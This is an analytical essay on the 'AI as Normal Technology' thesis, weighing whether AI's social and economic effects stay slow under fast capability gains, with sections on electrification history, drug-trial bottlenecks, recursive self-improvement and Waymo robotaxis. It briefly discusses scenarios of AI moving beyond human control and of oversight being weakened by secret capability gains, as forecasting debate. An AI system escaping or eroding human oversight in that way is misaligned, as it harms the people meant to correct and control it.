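# Would AI's effects be slow even if AI improved very fast? The diffusion claim in "AI as Normal Technology"

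## The claim that AI's effects will be slow however fast AI improves

*AI as Normal Technology* is an essay about the future of artificial intelligence by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it on April 15, 2025. Its main prediction is that AI will transform the economy and society over decades rather than years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more capable than it was in 2025, and they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet. But they think its effects will be slow because, after a capability exists, someone still has to build a product that works, people have to learn to use it, and firms and laws have to change around it. Faster AI research does not automatically speed up any of these steps.

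The essay appeared two weeks after AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon moves beyond human control. Readers have since treated the two as opposites.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that current AI is a tool that people control. The prediction is that this will stay true for the foreseeable future, and that AI will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies (those that many industries can use) did. The prescription is to treat AI like other powerful technologies, without drastic new policies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect social effects that nobody foresees, so "normal" does not mean dull or predictable. They present their timescale as the median outcome and give no probabilities. The prediction is hard to separate from the prescription, which makes it harder to test, because some of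 the delays in the argument are ones that Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to keep.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to society into four stages. *Invention* is developing new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *Innovation* is using those methods to make products and applications. *Adoption* is when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider social process through which use grows, and for a disruptive technology it may require changes in how firms work, in social norms and in law. A speed limit is anything that caps the pace of a stage. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, follow the example of writing software through all four stages.

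| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding in research |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much it helps users | Gap between capability and reliability |
| Adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time, safety |
| Diffusion | Software becomes extremely personalized | Economic indicators | Organizational change, laws and norms |

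Herding is the tendency of researchers to crowd around popular ideas. AI researchers sidelined neural networks for decades before these became the basis of the field. The number of AI papers was doubling in under two years when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, but they doubt that more papers mean a faster turnover of ideas. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through when more papers are published. Scott Alexander replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), published by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. He grants that conformity could one day slow AI research, as it could slow anything else, but sees little sign that it has. The argument for slow effects would still hold if neither herding nor anything else limited invention.

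The gap between capability and reliability matters more. A model may be able to do a task, but not reliably enough for people to delegate it. In a post that predates the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan gave the example of a food delivery app that works only 80 percent of the time. Methods that improve reliability also tend to be specific to one application, so developers have to repeat the work in each field. They often lack the information they need, because much of what an organization's staff know is not written down and privacy rules restrict access to other data. The gap between capability and reliability is also why Kapoor and Narayanan distrust benchmarks as a guide to AI's effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of test takers on the bar exam, but the exam rewards knowledge of the law and is a poor measure of the skills that legal practice depends on.

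Better AI could probably reduce unreliability more directly than any other limit in the table, since reliability is partly a property of the model. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in the same post that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, already seemed more reliable.

Even when a product is free and goes online everywhere at once, people need time to change their habits, find out what it is good for and learn to avoid its risks. Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety adds a further delay. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind current language models. "AI as Normal Technology" illustrates what can go wrong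 with a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results relied partly on information that would come too late to be useful.

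These examples come from courts, insurers, welfare agencies and hospitals, which have good reasons to be careful. Alexander objects that these are the most conservative users, and that the most aggressive users will set the pace. The evidence supports a long delay in those settings, but it is weaker support for a general claim about AI.

Changes to organizations and laws come last and are the least predictable, because they often require many people to act together. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks. Some legal limits predate the current wave of AI, such as the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. Others are newer, such as the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Governments can also add limits after something goes wrong. Automated trading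 probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, when U.S. share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers that halt trading.

In *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the paper, Steve Newman describes feedback loops between the stages, in which later stages depend on earlier ones but developers can improve the earlier ones only with what they learn from real use. A chess program can get that feedback by playing against itself for a few hours, but a medical tool has to get it from patients. On this view, wherever a skill cannot be practiced in a computer, each round of progress has to wait until people have put the previous round to work, which would slow down invention itself.

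### Factory electrification

Narayanan and Kapoor support this claim with the history of electrification in American factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and central generating stations followed within a few years, but twenty years later little had changed on the factory floor. Steam engines still provided around 80 percent of the capacity for driving machinery at the turn of the century, according to Devine (1983), and an online summary of David's *The Dynamo & the Computer* puts the share of electric motors at less than 5 percent in 1899.

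The main obstacle was the design of existing factories. According to the History News Network's account of David's paper, a steam-powered plant ran an entire production line from one huge engine. Belts drove all the machines at the same speed, and owners arranged the work on several floors around the engine to keep the machines close to it. Owners who replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts gained very little.

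Output rose once engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could remove the shafts and belts, and no longer needed to be tall and heavily built. Managers could now arrange machines in the order in which the work passed through them, though firms in many industries had to find the best arrangement by experiment. The new plants gave workers more autonomy, which changed whom employers hired and how they trained them. Devine, in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the shift from shafts to individual motors to between 1880 and 1930. Electricity also reduced the energy that machinery needed, but Devine considers this a smaller benefit than the increase in output from the same capital and labor.

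By 1920 electricity had overtaken steam as the main way to drive machinery. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) reports that it provided 80 percent of power by 1930. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes a marked acceleration in U.S. manufacturing productivity after World War I and attributes it to a new kind of factory built around the dynamo. Productivity in 13 of 14 major industry groups grew faster from 1919 to 1929 than in the decade before. Before this acceleration, dynamos had been "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years, in a phrase that Narayanan and Kapoor quote.

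The figures behind this account mostly describe whole industries. The manufacturing census's factory-level records have not survived, so it is hard to measure how electricity affected individual plants. *Gains from factory electrification* uses state reports on North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 to fill part of this gap. Steam power shows a similar lag. An IMF article (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam in the nineteenth century came only after 1830 and were smaller than scholars had believed. Steam-powered industries were at first too small to have much effect on the economy as a whole, and the full benefit required moving workers into factories.

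Poor motors did not cause most of the delay, and this is the fact that matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A far better motor in 1895, connected to the same shafts, would have done little for its owner. If AI resembles electricity in this respect, a far better model delivered to an unchanged hospital or law firm will also do little at first. But the analogy leaves out that a capable enough AI system might do some of the work of reorganizing the hospital or firm, whereas no electric motor could plan a new factory.

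### How long adoption has taken, and whether it is getting faster

Economists have measured adoption delays for many technologies besides electricity. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the list to 31 technologies, adding newer ones in computing, communications and sustainable energy, and estimated an average delay of 41 years across 139 countries.

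Both averages are weaker evidence for a timescale of decades than they look. They combine rich and poor countries, so we can't infer much from them about how long adoption takes in the country that invented a technology. Comin and Hobijn also found that countries have adopted newer technologies faster than older ones, and the later paper reports that the delays have declined. Applying the 45-year average directly to AI would therefore probably overstate the wait.

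Although technologies now arrive sooner, how much people use them after that is a separate measure. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. In the working paper's estimates, developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

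The 2025 essay claims that diffusion may be no faster today than it used to be. The economists' findings contradict this if diffusion means the arrival of a technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor mean the intensity of its use. They object that comparisons between generative AI and the personal computer ignore both the hours of use and the high price of an early computer. They later wrote that "deployment is not diffusion", since a company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people in a day and most of them may hardly use it. They accept that instant availability has removed one old source of delay, and think it has probably made diffusion slightly faster. The long-run data cannot show whether the effect is only slight, because no technology in them reached its users as quickly as a chatbot does.

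### Takeoff speed and the claim of independence

So far the argument concerns AI that improves at roughly the pace of the recent past. Many AI researchers worry about much faster improvement. They use the term *takeoff speed* for how quickly AI capabilities rise from about human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would take months or a few years, while a slow one would take decades.

The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is *recursive self-improvement*, or RSI, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If a model could write code and run experiments as well as the researchers who built it, its developer could set thousands of copies to work on the next model. That model would be a better researcher, so the one after it might arrive sooner, and the process would continue until something other than research skill, such as computing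 power, limited it. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected such a loop to begin within two to ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff. They think automation will more likely take over AI development gradually, with no single moment at which recursive self-improvement arrives. Alexander replies that gradual change can still be fast, and that the growth curves in the AI Futures Project's own model have no jumps either.

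Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for slow effects on the loop between innovation and diffusion. They say this argument is "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up," because both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when researchers develop it. They therefore consider the speed of progress in methods "not directly relevant" to the effects.

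*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the position in September 2025. It argues that a long chain of causes connects a gain in capability to its effect on society, which gives people many points at which to intervene. It says this holds even if AI learns to improve itself, because many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, making software more intelligent does not shorten a hospital's process for approving it. A footnote acknowledges that the position is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

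News about capabilities therefore cannot count for or against the thesis; only evidence about adoption and effects can. The guide came out soon after OpenAI's GPT-5, which had disappointed many people, and some of them had warmed to the essay as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they had misunderstood it, because neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day should change how sympathetic anyone is to the thesis. Their position is consistent, and it means that AI's rapid progress since then does not by itself refute the thesis.

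The guide is less clear about how much the thesis claims. It calls the core of the thesis "almost tautological" and "a very weak claim", and if the core is only that products, users and institutions stand between an invention and its effects, few people would disagree. The essay makes a much stronger prediction, that these intermediate steps take decades, and its sentence about arbitrary speed adds that no acceleration in AI methods would change this. A reader can accept that the steps exist and still think that advanced AI would get through them quickly. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan again attributed AI's slow effects on the labor market to the need to build products, reorganize work and satisfy regulators, and they made a separate argument about deliberate misuse.

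Some of the external limits are physical, such as the time a drug trial needs to show whether patients recover, but others last only as long as people choose to maintain them, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge with the words "and should be". Newman reduces the whole essay to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and the choice is to keep people in charge and not to cut corners on safety. If Newman is right, it is doubtful that the conclusion is independent of takeoff speed, since the prediction is partly about takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor's wording does not allow for a condition on takeoff speed. It is therefore unclear whether their conclusion holds at every speed, or only at speeds slow enough that human institutions still decide when and how AI gets used.

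## What independence from takeoff speed would mean

The claim that AI's effects do not depend on takeoff speed could mean three things. The first is that news of more capable AI should not change anyone's view of how soon AI will affect society. The second is that the effects would stay slow even if researchers improved AI methods much faster than they do now. The third is that the effects would stay slow even if someone built AI that can do virtually everything people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor have asserted the first two and given up the third.

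*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* tells readers to disregard both disappointing models and sudden breakthroughs, which makes sense only if AI's effects would be slow in either case. But the guide makes an exception for signs that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) have become capable enough to transform a particular field. Kapoor and Narayanan want the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which they run to test agents, to detect when this happens. They consider such thresholds necessary for large effects, though not always sufficient. Crossing one would not refute their thesis, but they expect it to test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely.

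Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2025 newsletter essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, repeats the original essay's claim about methods, with innovation and diffusion still happening "at human speed." Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* supports them. It lists court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political resistance as things that would slow the automation of the economy however quickly models improved, and it complains that people dismiss these obstacles with a remark about competitive pressure.

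A later version of the claim is milder. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organizational change would limit the pace of transformation "more than progress in capabilities." In this version, progress in capabilities can have some influence on the pace, which the 2025 essay did not allow.

Kapoor and Narayanan once came close to saying that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, would have slow effects. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that if a company declares it has built AGI, "based on whatever definition, it is not an actionable event." But they had in mind a much more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and use tools as it reasoned. They thought such a system would arguably count as AGI, even though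 it could not learn new skills from experience without further training. Six months later they considered AI without that limit and reached a different conclusion.

### The joint statement on strong AGI

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They wrote it with three members of the AI 2027 team, their best-known opponents, and with Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who brought the group together. The article sets out what the two sides agree on and defines *strong AGI*, which the group calls "humans in the cloud" for short, as AI systems that can learn, adapt, generalize to new situations, operate on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything humans can do, faster and more cheaply.

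Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automates one task, the people who did it will probably be able to move to another. When it automates one part of AI research, other parts will limit progress, so research will speed up, but not dramatically. Industries will hand tasks to AI as they become convinced it is reliable and build the systems and routines it needs. The AI 2027 team's only qualification is that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

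The two sides also agree that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, "things would not be normal at all," and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this would mean their view has "failed and/or is no longer useful." The Asterisk statement explains that strong AGI would, by definition, match or exceed top humans at reliability and learning, so the gap between capability and reliability would no longer protect anyone's job. It would also be better than people at moving to new tasks, which would undermine the argument in *AGI is not a milestone* that people will shift to whatever AI has not yet automated.

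How much this concedes depends on whether "deployed" means available or widely used. Elsewhere, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. If they meant only that strong AGI was available, they have conceded that their thesis would then fail even if adoption was slow. The concession is much smaller if they meant widespread use, since few people doubt that strong AGI would matter once every industry relied on it. The statement's reasoning fits availability better, because it rests on what strong AGI could do rather than on how many firms had adopted it.

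The statement leaves open what would happen if a company built strong AGI and kept it for its own use. But it says that rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because secrecy would hinder oversight and coordination. If so, at least some of the danger would exist before anyone outside the company could use the system, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's view that risks arise mainly from deployment.

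Narayanan and Kapoor think that if strong AGI comes about gradually, their framework could remain helpful along the way, though they regard strong AGI itself as too distant to plan for. The normal technology thesis fails if strong AGI arrives within a decade but may survive if equally capable systems arrive slowly, so by their own account it depends on takeoff speed.

### The footnote on recursive self-improvement

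Two months before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in the footnote to the guide that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. The joint statement quotes that footnote.

In probability theory, two things are independent if learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The thesis would be independent of RSI in this sense if a person should be equally confident in it whether or not RSI happens. The footnote denies exactly that. It does not say how much difference RSI would make, but an invented example shows why the size matters. Suppose that someone is 90 percent confident in slow effects if RSI does not happen and 50 percent confident if it does. Their overall confidence is an average of the two, weighted by the chance of RSI:

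P(slow) = P(slow, given no RSI) × P(no RSI) + P(slow, given RSI) × P(RSI)

If the chance of RSI is 20 percent, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 82 percent. If the chance is 60 percent, the result is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 66 percent. The assumptions about firms, hospitals and laws are the same in both calculations.

The example also shows that the advice to disregard news about capabilities holds only for news that barely changes the chance of RSI. A breakthrough that raised that chance from 20 to 60 percent should lower this person's confidence in the thesis by 16 percentage points. A more convenient chatbot might not change the chance much, but an AI system that can plan and run good AI research would.

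Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that RSI would be evidence against their thesis without speeding up AI's effects. In the guide, they describe their view as a set of assumptions that support each other, and say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. On this reading, RSI would show that they had misunderstood AI progress, which would be a reason to doubt their other assumptions too, even though it would not make a hospital approve software any sooner. But *AGI is not a milestone* also suggests a more direct link, allowing that RSI might bring "some discontinuities in impact," even if widespread diffusion were slower.

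The condition had been in footnotes, but in 2026 Narayanan stated it in a keynote to a machine learning conference. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the example. The talk also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In a note on Anthropic's measurements of its own AI development, Narayanan explained why people would still have a role even if AI automated every task. He argued that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the work in between, which is hard to formalize but still essential. But he thinks "full RSI" can break the balance between human and AI control, because people would no longer have enough points at which to oversee the process. He proposes regulating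 this closed loop.

### Why faster discovery might not bring a new drug much sooner

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to explain how bottlenecks limit AI's effects. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic might answer that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but that clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right that clinical trials are the bottleneck.

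Suppose a drug takes 5 years to discover, 6 years to test in trials, 1 year for a regulator to review and 5 years to come into general use. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real drugs.

| Stage (years) | Starting point | Discovery ten times faster | Instant discovery | Discovery ten times faster, trials and uptake halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trials | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
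| Review | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uptake | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 17 | 12.5 | 12 | 7 |

Making discovery ten times faster shortens the whole process by about a quarter, and making it instant saves only another six months. This is a small example of the normal technology thesis, because past a certain point, more capability in the laboratory makes almost no difference to when patients benefit. The result depends on discovery being a modest share of the total. If discovery took 12 of the 17 years, making it instant would cut the wait to 5 years.

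The stages after discovery matter more. Halving the time for trials and uptake while leaving discovery at 5 years would cut the total to 11.5 years, slightly less than if discovery were instant and the other stages were unchanged. So Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics mostly about whether AI can shorten these later stages.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a better thinker can spend less time on experiments. It may realize that old observations already contain the answer, making a new test unnecessary. It may find a faster test that is about as reliable, or run many quick, less reliable tests at the same time. It may also combine several tests into one experiment whose results people couldn't untangle. The page adds that modern AI systems can already learn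 to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation.

These methods would probably help most early in testing, when researchers choose which compounds to try in people. They would help less with a trial that must show whether patients are still healthy after three years. Running more trials in parallel would not shorten that wait. A reliable early sign of long-term health would, but researchers would first have to show that it predicts the outcome, which could itself take years.

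Other parts of the delay depend on what societies allow. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2025 that societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues treated the bottleneck in clinical trials as only a starting point for analysis. They ask whether testing could be made faster, what stands in the way of testing drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators might change their processes. One can consistently oppose reckless experiments and want faster trials, but then the 6 years in the example are not fixed. AI could also speed up trials without running any itself, because a large stock of promising, untested drugs would make delay more harmful and be a strong political argument for shortening trials.

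Even in the most favorable column, the wait is 7 years. For AI to transform medicine within a year or two of a takeoff, as some critics expect, the later stages would have to shrink by far more than half.

### Delays and limits on throughput

A fixed delay postpones a burst of change without making it more gradual. If every drug took 12 years to get from discovery to general use, and AI increased discoveries tenfold within a single year, the number of new drugs reaching patients would also increase tenfold within a single year, 12 years later. People would have time to prepare, but the change would then be as abrupt as the advance in the laboratory.

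A limit on throughput works differently from a fixed delay. Suppose 500 drugs finish their trials at the same time. If review takes a year and the regulator can review any number at once, all 500 become available a year later. If the regulator can approve only 50 a year, the last of them becomes available after ten years. Discovering another 500 drugs would lengthen the queue but not raise the number approved each year. Only a limit of this kind makes the pace of effects independent of the pace of discovery, and only while the limit stays in place. Even then, better AI could help decide which drugs should go first, so the most valuable ones might still arrive early.

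Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "speed limit" for both delays and limits on throughput. The time a person needs to learn a new tool is mostly a delay, because millions of people can learn at the same time. Safety testing is a delay when tests can run in parallel, but it limits throughput when there are too few patients, laboratories or inspectors. Changes to organizations and laws are probably closest to a true limit on throughput, since a firm can manage only so many reorganizations at once and a legislature can debate only so many bills. The essay predicts both that AI's effects will take decades and that they will be gradual, but delays alone would support only the prediction that they will come late.

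The difference is also hard to observe in advance. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a future in which automated AI research greatly accelerates capabilities while most of the public and most policymakers barely notice, especially at first. Commentators would then conclude that the predictions had failed again. A few quiet years after a large advance would fit both a permanently slow process and a fast one whose effects had not yet appeared. To tell the two apart, someone would have to count what was waiting at each stage, such as drugs in trials.

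Research on regulation gives some reason to prefer limits on the rate of change. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model how to regulate a technology when learning about it comes both from expanding its use and from letting time pass. They find that an adaptive cap on how quickly the technology can grow gives the best guarantee against bad outcomes, and that it is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Their result applies to a cap that a government sets deliberately and adjusts as it learns. The obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe mostly exist for other reasons, and nobody has adjusted them to the pace of AI.

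### How capability and adoption affect each other

The drug example assumes that the speed of discovery and the length of the later stages don't affect each other. In practice, better AI may speed up adoption, and improving AI may require adoption.

*Lab vs. Life* suggests three ways AI might shorten adoption. Firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies, but a flexible enough AI system might adapt to jobs as they already exist. AI might also be so useful that firms adopt it despite the obstacles. Or a few early adopters might outcompete everyone more cautious. These could include startups, countries with little regulation, and companies that disregard the rules, as Uber disregarded taxi laws.

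Kapoor and Narayanan reject this for the economy as a whole. The guide summarizes their economic argument as "diffusion barriers won't be overcome through capability improvement." They report that the parts of a workflow AI can take over are unlikely to be the bottleneck, because earlier technologies have already captured much of the gain from automating them. The bottlenecks tend to involve regulation or other outside constraints. They add that competition in law and scientific research is so strong that higher productivity mostly fuels an arms race and adds little of value to society. These observations are about AI that can do some parts of a job. They apply less to strong AGI, which by definition could do the other parts too, although it would still face the regulations.

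Narayanan and Kapoor's case relies just as much on AI's dependence on adoption, through the feedback loop that Newman describes. In the Asterisk statement, they apply this idea to strong AGI, which they call a joint property of a system and its environment. They expect that nobody will develop it in a laboratory, for instance by making language models larger, and that it will need a feedback loop with the real world, which will limit the pace. Self-driving cars are their main evidence for how slow the loop can be.

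If strong AGI can emerge only as fast as people put AI to use, then a company cannot develop it privately in a few months, and a fast takeoff to strong AGI is impossible. This limit also explains how Narayanan and Kapoor can hold both that AI's effects would be slow however fast methods improve and that strong AGI within a decade would refute their thesis. Methods could improve at any speed without producing strong AGI, because strong AGI would also require experience of the world. Without this limit, the two positions conflict, because very fast progress in methods would lead to strong AGI within a decade.

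The strength of the claim depends partly on what counts as an ability. *AGI is not a milestone* gives the example of a medical researcher. Whether AI can outperform one depends in part on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. Kapoor and Narayanan say society should not and will not allow this, so AI cannot do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is. If ability includes permission, then almost by definition no laboratory can build strong AGI. But a human researcher does not become less skilled when an ethics board turns down a trial. An AI system with the same skills could start work as soon as it had permission, and getting permission can take much less time than developing the skills.

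Feedback also may not have to be slow. A reader commenting on the Asterisk statement points out that the world is already full of sensors, deployed AI systems and records of how people use them. If learning from use is the constraint, a product that reaches hundreds of millions of people in a day could gather experience much faster than a small fleet of test cars. This would help most with tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, and less where an error could kill someone or the result takes years to appear.

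### Newman's reading, and whether RSI is a crux

Newman summarizes the thesis as one prediction and one choice, but this condenses a longer list of assumptions. According to *Lab vs. Life*, the prediction requires that AI either not quickly become superhuman even in fields that seem suited to training in a laboratory, such as software engineering, or not carry its abilities over from those fields to others. Proponents of fast timelines particularly doubt the second possibility. They suggest that an AI that is superhuman at programming might have acquired general skills, such as planning and carrying out long projects, that would let it improve in other fields without much feedback.

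Newman notes that the appeal of capable AI would influence the choice to keep people in charge. A company may willingly keep a person in the loop when it loses little by doing so, but may reconsider when that person becomes the slowest and least reliable part of the process. If so, faster progress would make companies less willing to keep people in charge, as well as testing the prediction that AI's effects will be slow.

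Newman concludes that to tell which future is coming, people should watch whether AI capabilities are improving very fast or at an ordinary pace. Narayanan and Kapoor give nearly the opposite advice, to watch adoption and effects. They reviewed a draft of Newman's essay and pointed out several errors, but Newman takes responsibility for any remaining misinterpretations, so their review is not an endorsement.

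They address this most clearly in the guide, in a reply to Scott Alexander, who had been surprised that the original essay said so little about RSI. They write that RSI "is not a crux for us," meaning that their conclusion does not depend on it. Their reason is again external bottlenecks, here to "building and deploying powerful AI systems." The diffusion argument covers deploying, but building involves a separate claim, that the outside world also limits how powerful an AI system anyone can create.

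If that claim about building is right, RSI would produce better methods but not a sudden jump to strong AGI, and Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that their conclusion does not depend on it. If the claim is wrong, RSI could produce strong AGI within a few years, and they accept that their view would then fail. The AI 2027 team expects something like this. In the Asterisk statement, the team's three members gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and they expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan try to find out how close full automation is with their own tests, which they describe in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

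## Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their main example of how the outside world slows the development of AI as well as its use. Developers spent about two decades and many billions of dollars on the technology before driverless taxis became common in a few cities. Narayanan and Kapoor say the software could improve only as fast as the cars could safely gain experience, and they expect the same limit to apply to strong AGI.

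### How the cars learned

A developer starts with a car that can handle easy roads in good weather, with a person ready to take over. Each drive records what other road users did and where the software went wrong. Engineers use the recordings to improve the software. The car can then drive in harder conditions, which yield more realistic data for the next version. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a feedback loop between adoption and innovation, and in their World Bank slides they make the general point that AI now "needs to learn by doing."

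"AI as Normal Technology" compares this loop to the way AlphaZero learned chess, in a passage that the AI Futures Project later singled out for criticism. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with little more than a description of the game and improved by playing against itself. The paper argues that self-driving cars took two decades, rather than the few hours AlphaZero needed, because safety limited how much bigger each round could be than the one before.

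A little arithmetic shows how strong such a limit can be. Suppose a developer can multiply its fleet by a factor g in each round, and a round lasts T years. Growing from N₀ cars to N cars then takes

time = T × ln(N / N₀) / ln(g)

With one round of expansion a year, a fleet takes about ten years to grow from 10 cars to 10,000 if it can double each time, and three years if it can grow tenfold. Better AI speeds this up only if it shortens the rounds or leads people to accept bigger increases.

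*Lab vs. Life* says AlphaZero needed three hours of training to become better at chess than any human in history. A chess game inside a computer is the real game, the rules determine who won, and a loss hurts nobody. Car developers, however, have no perfect copy of a city to practice in. Newman gives the example of a group of Waymo robotaxis that crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another. Engineers could have simulated this only if they had thought of it first. Prospect reports that the pair blame the long delay on the number of unusual situations that drivers meet.

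But driving is closer to chess than this contrast suggests. Two months before the essay, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reported in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* that software had learned to drive realistically entirely through self-play in a simulator. On one machine with eight graphics processors, the simulator produced 42 years of driving experience per hour. The software drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometers, nearly four times as far as Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by September 2026.

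Some companies now rely on this approach. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving software, argues that software trained on human driving tends to drive like a human, and that road driving alone provides too few dangerous moments. It therefore has simulated drivers learn by trial and error with one another, and uses them to generate millions of difficult merges, cut-ins and near misses. Simulation can replace many rounds of the loop, but probably not all, because someone still has to check the simulated traffic against real streets.

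### Robotaxis in late 2026

In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had about 4,000 vehicles in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It also had an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

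The service is less widespread than the number of cities suggests. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, together about half the fleet. Houston and Orlando had a little over 50 each. All of the cities are in the South or West of the United States, and few get much snow.

Driverless travel has grown very fast over the past two years. Waymo's cars drove roughly 50 million miles without a driver in four cities from 2021 through 2024. They now drive about that far every three months, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

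Ride numbers in California, which the state's Public Utilities Commission collects, have risen less smoothly. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50 percent more than a year earlier, but rides for the whole quarter fell 3 percent from the previous one. Hubbard links the dip to Waymo's pause in freeway driving, which lasted more than two months, until the end of July. The cars had no passenger aboard for nearly half of the quarter's miles. Waymo's remote staff helped cars almost 162,000 times, or about four times per 100 rides, so the service still depends on people.

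The cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's own figures, which show 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles and reports larger reductions for pedestrians and cyclists.

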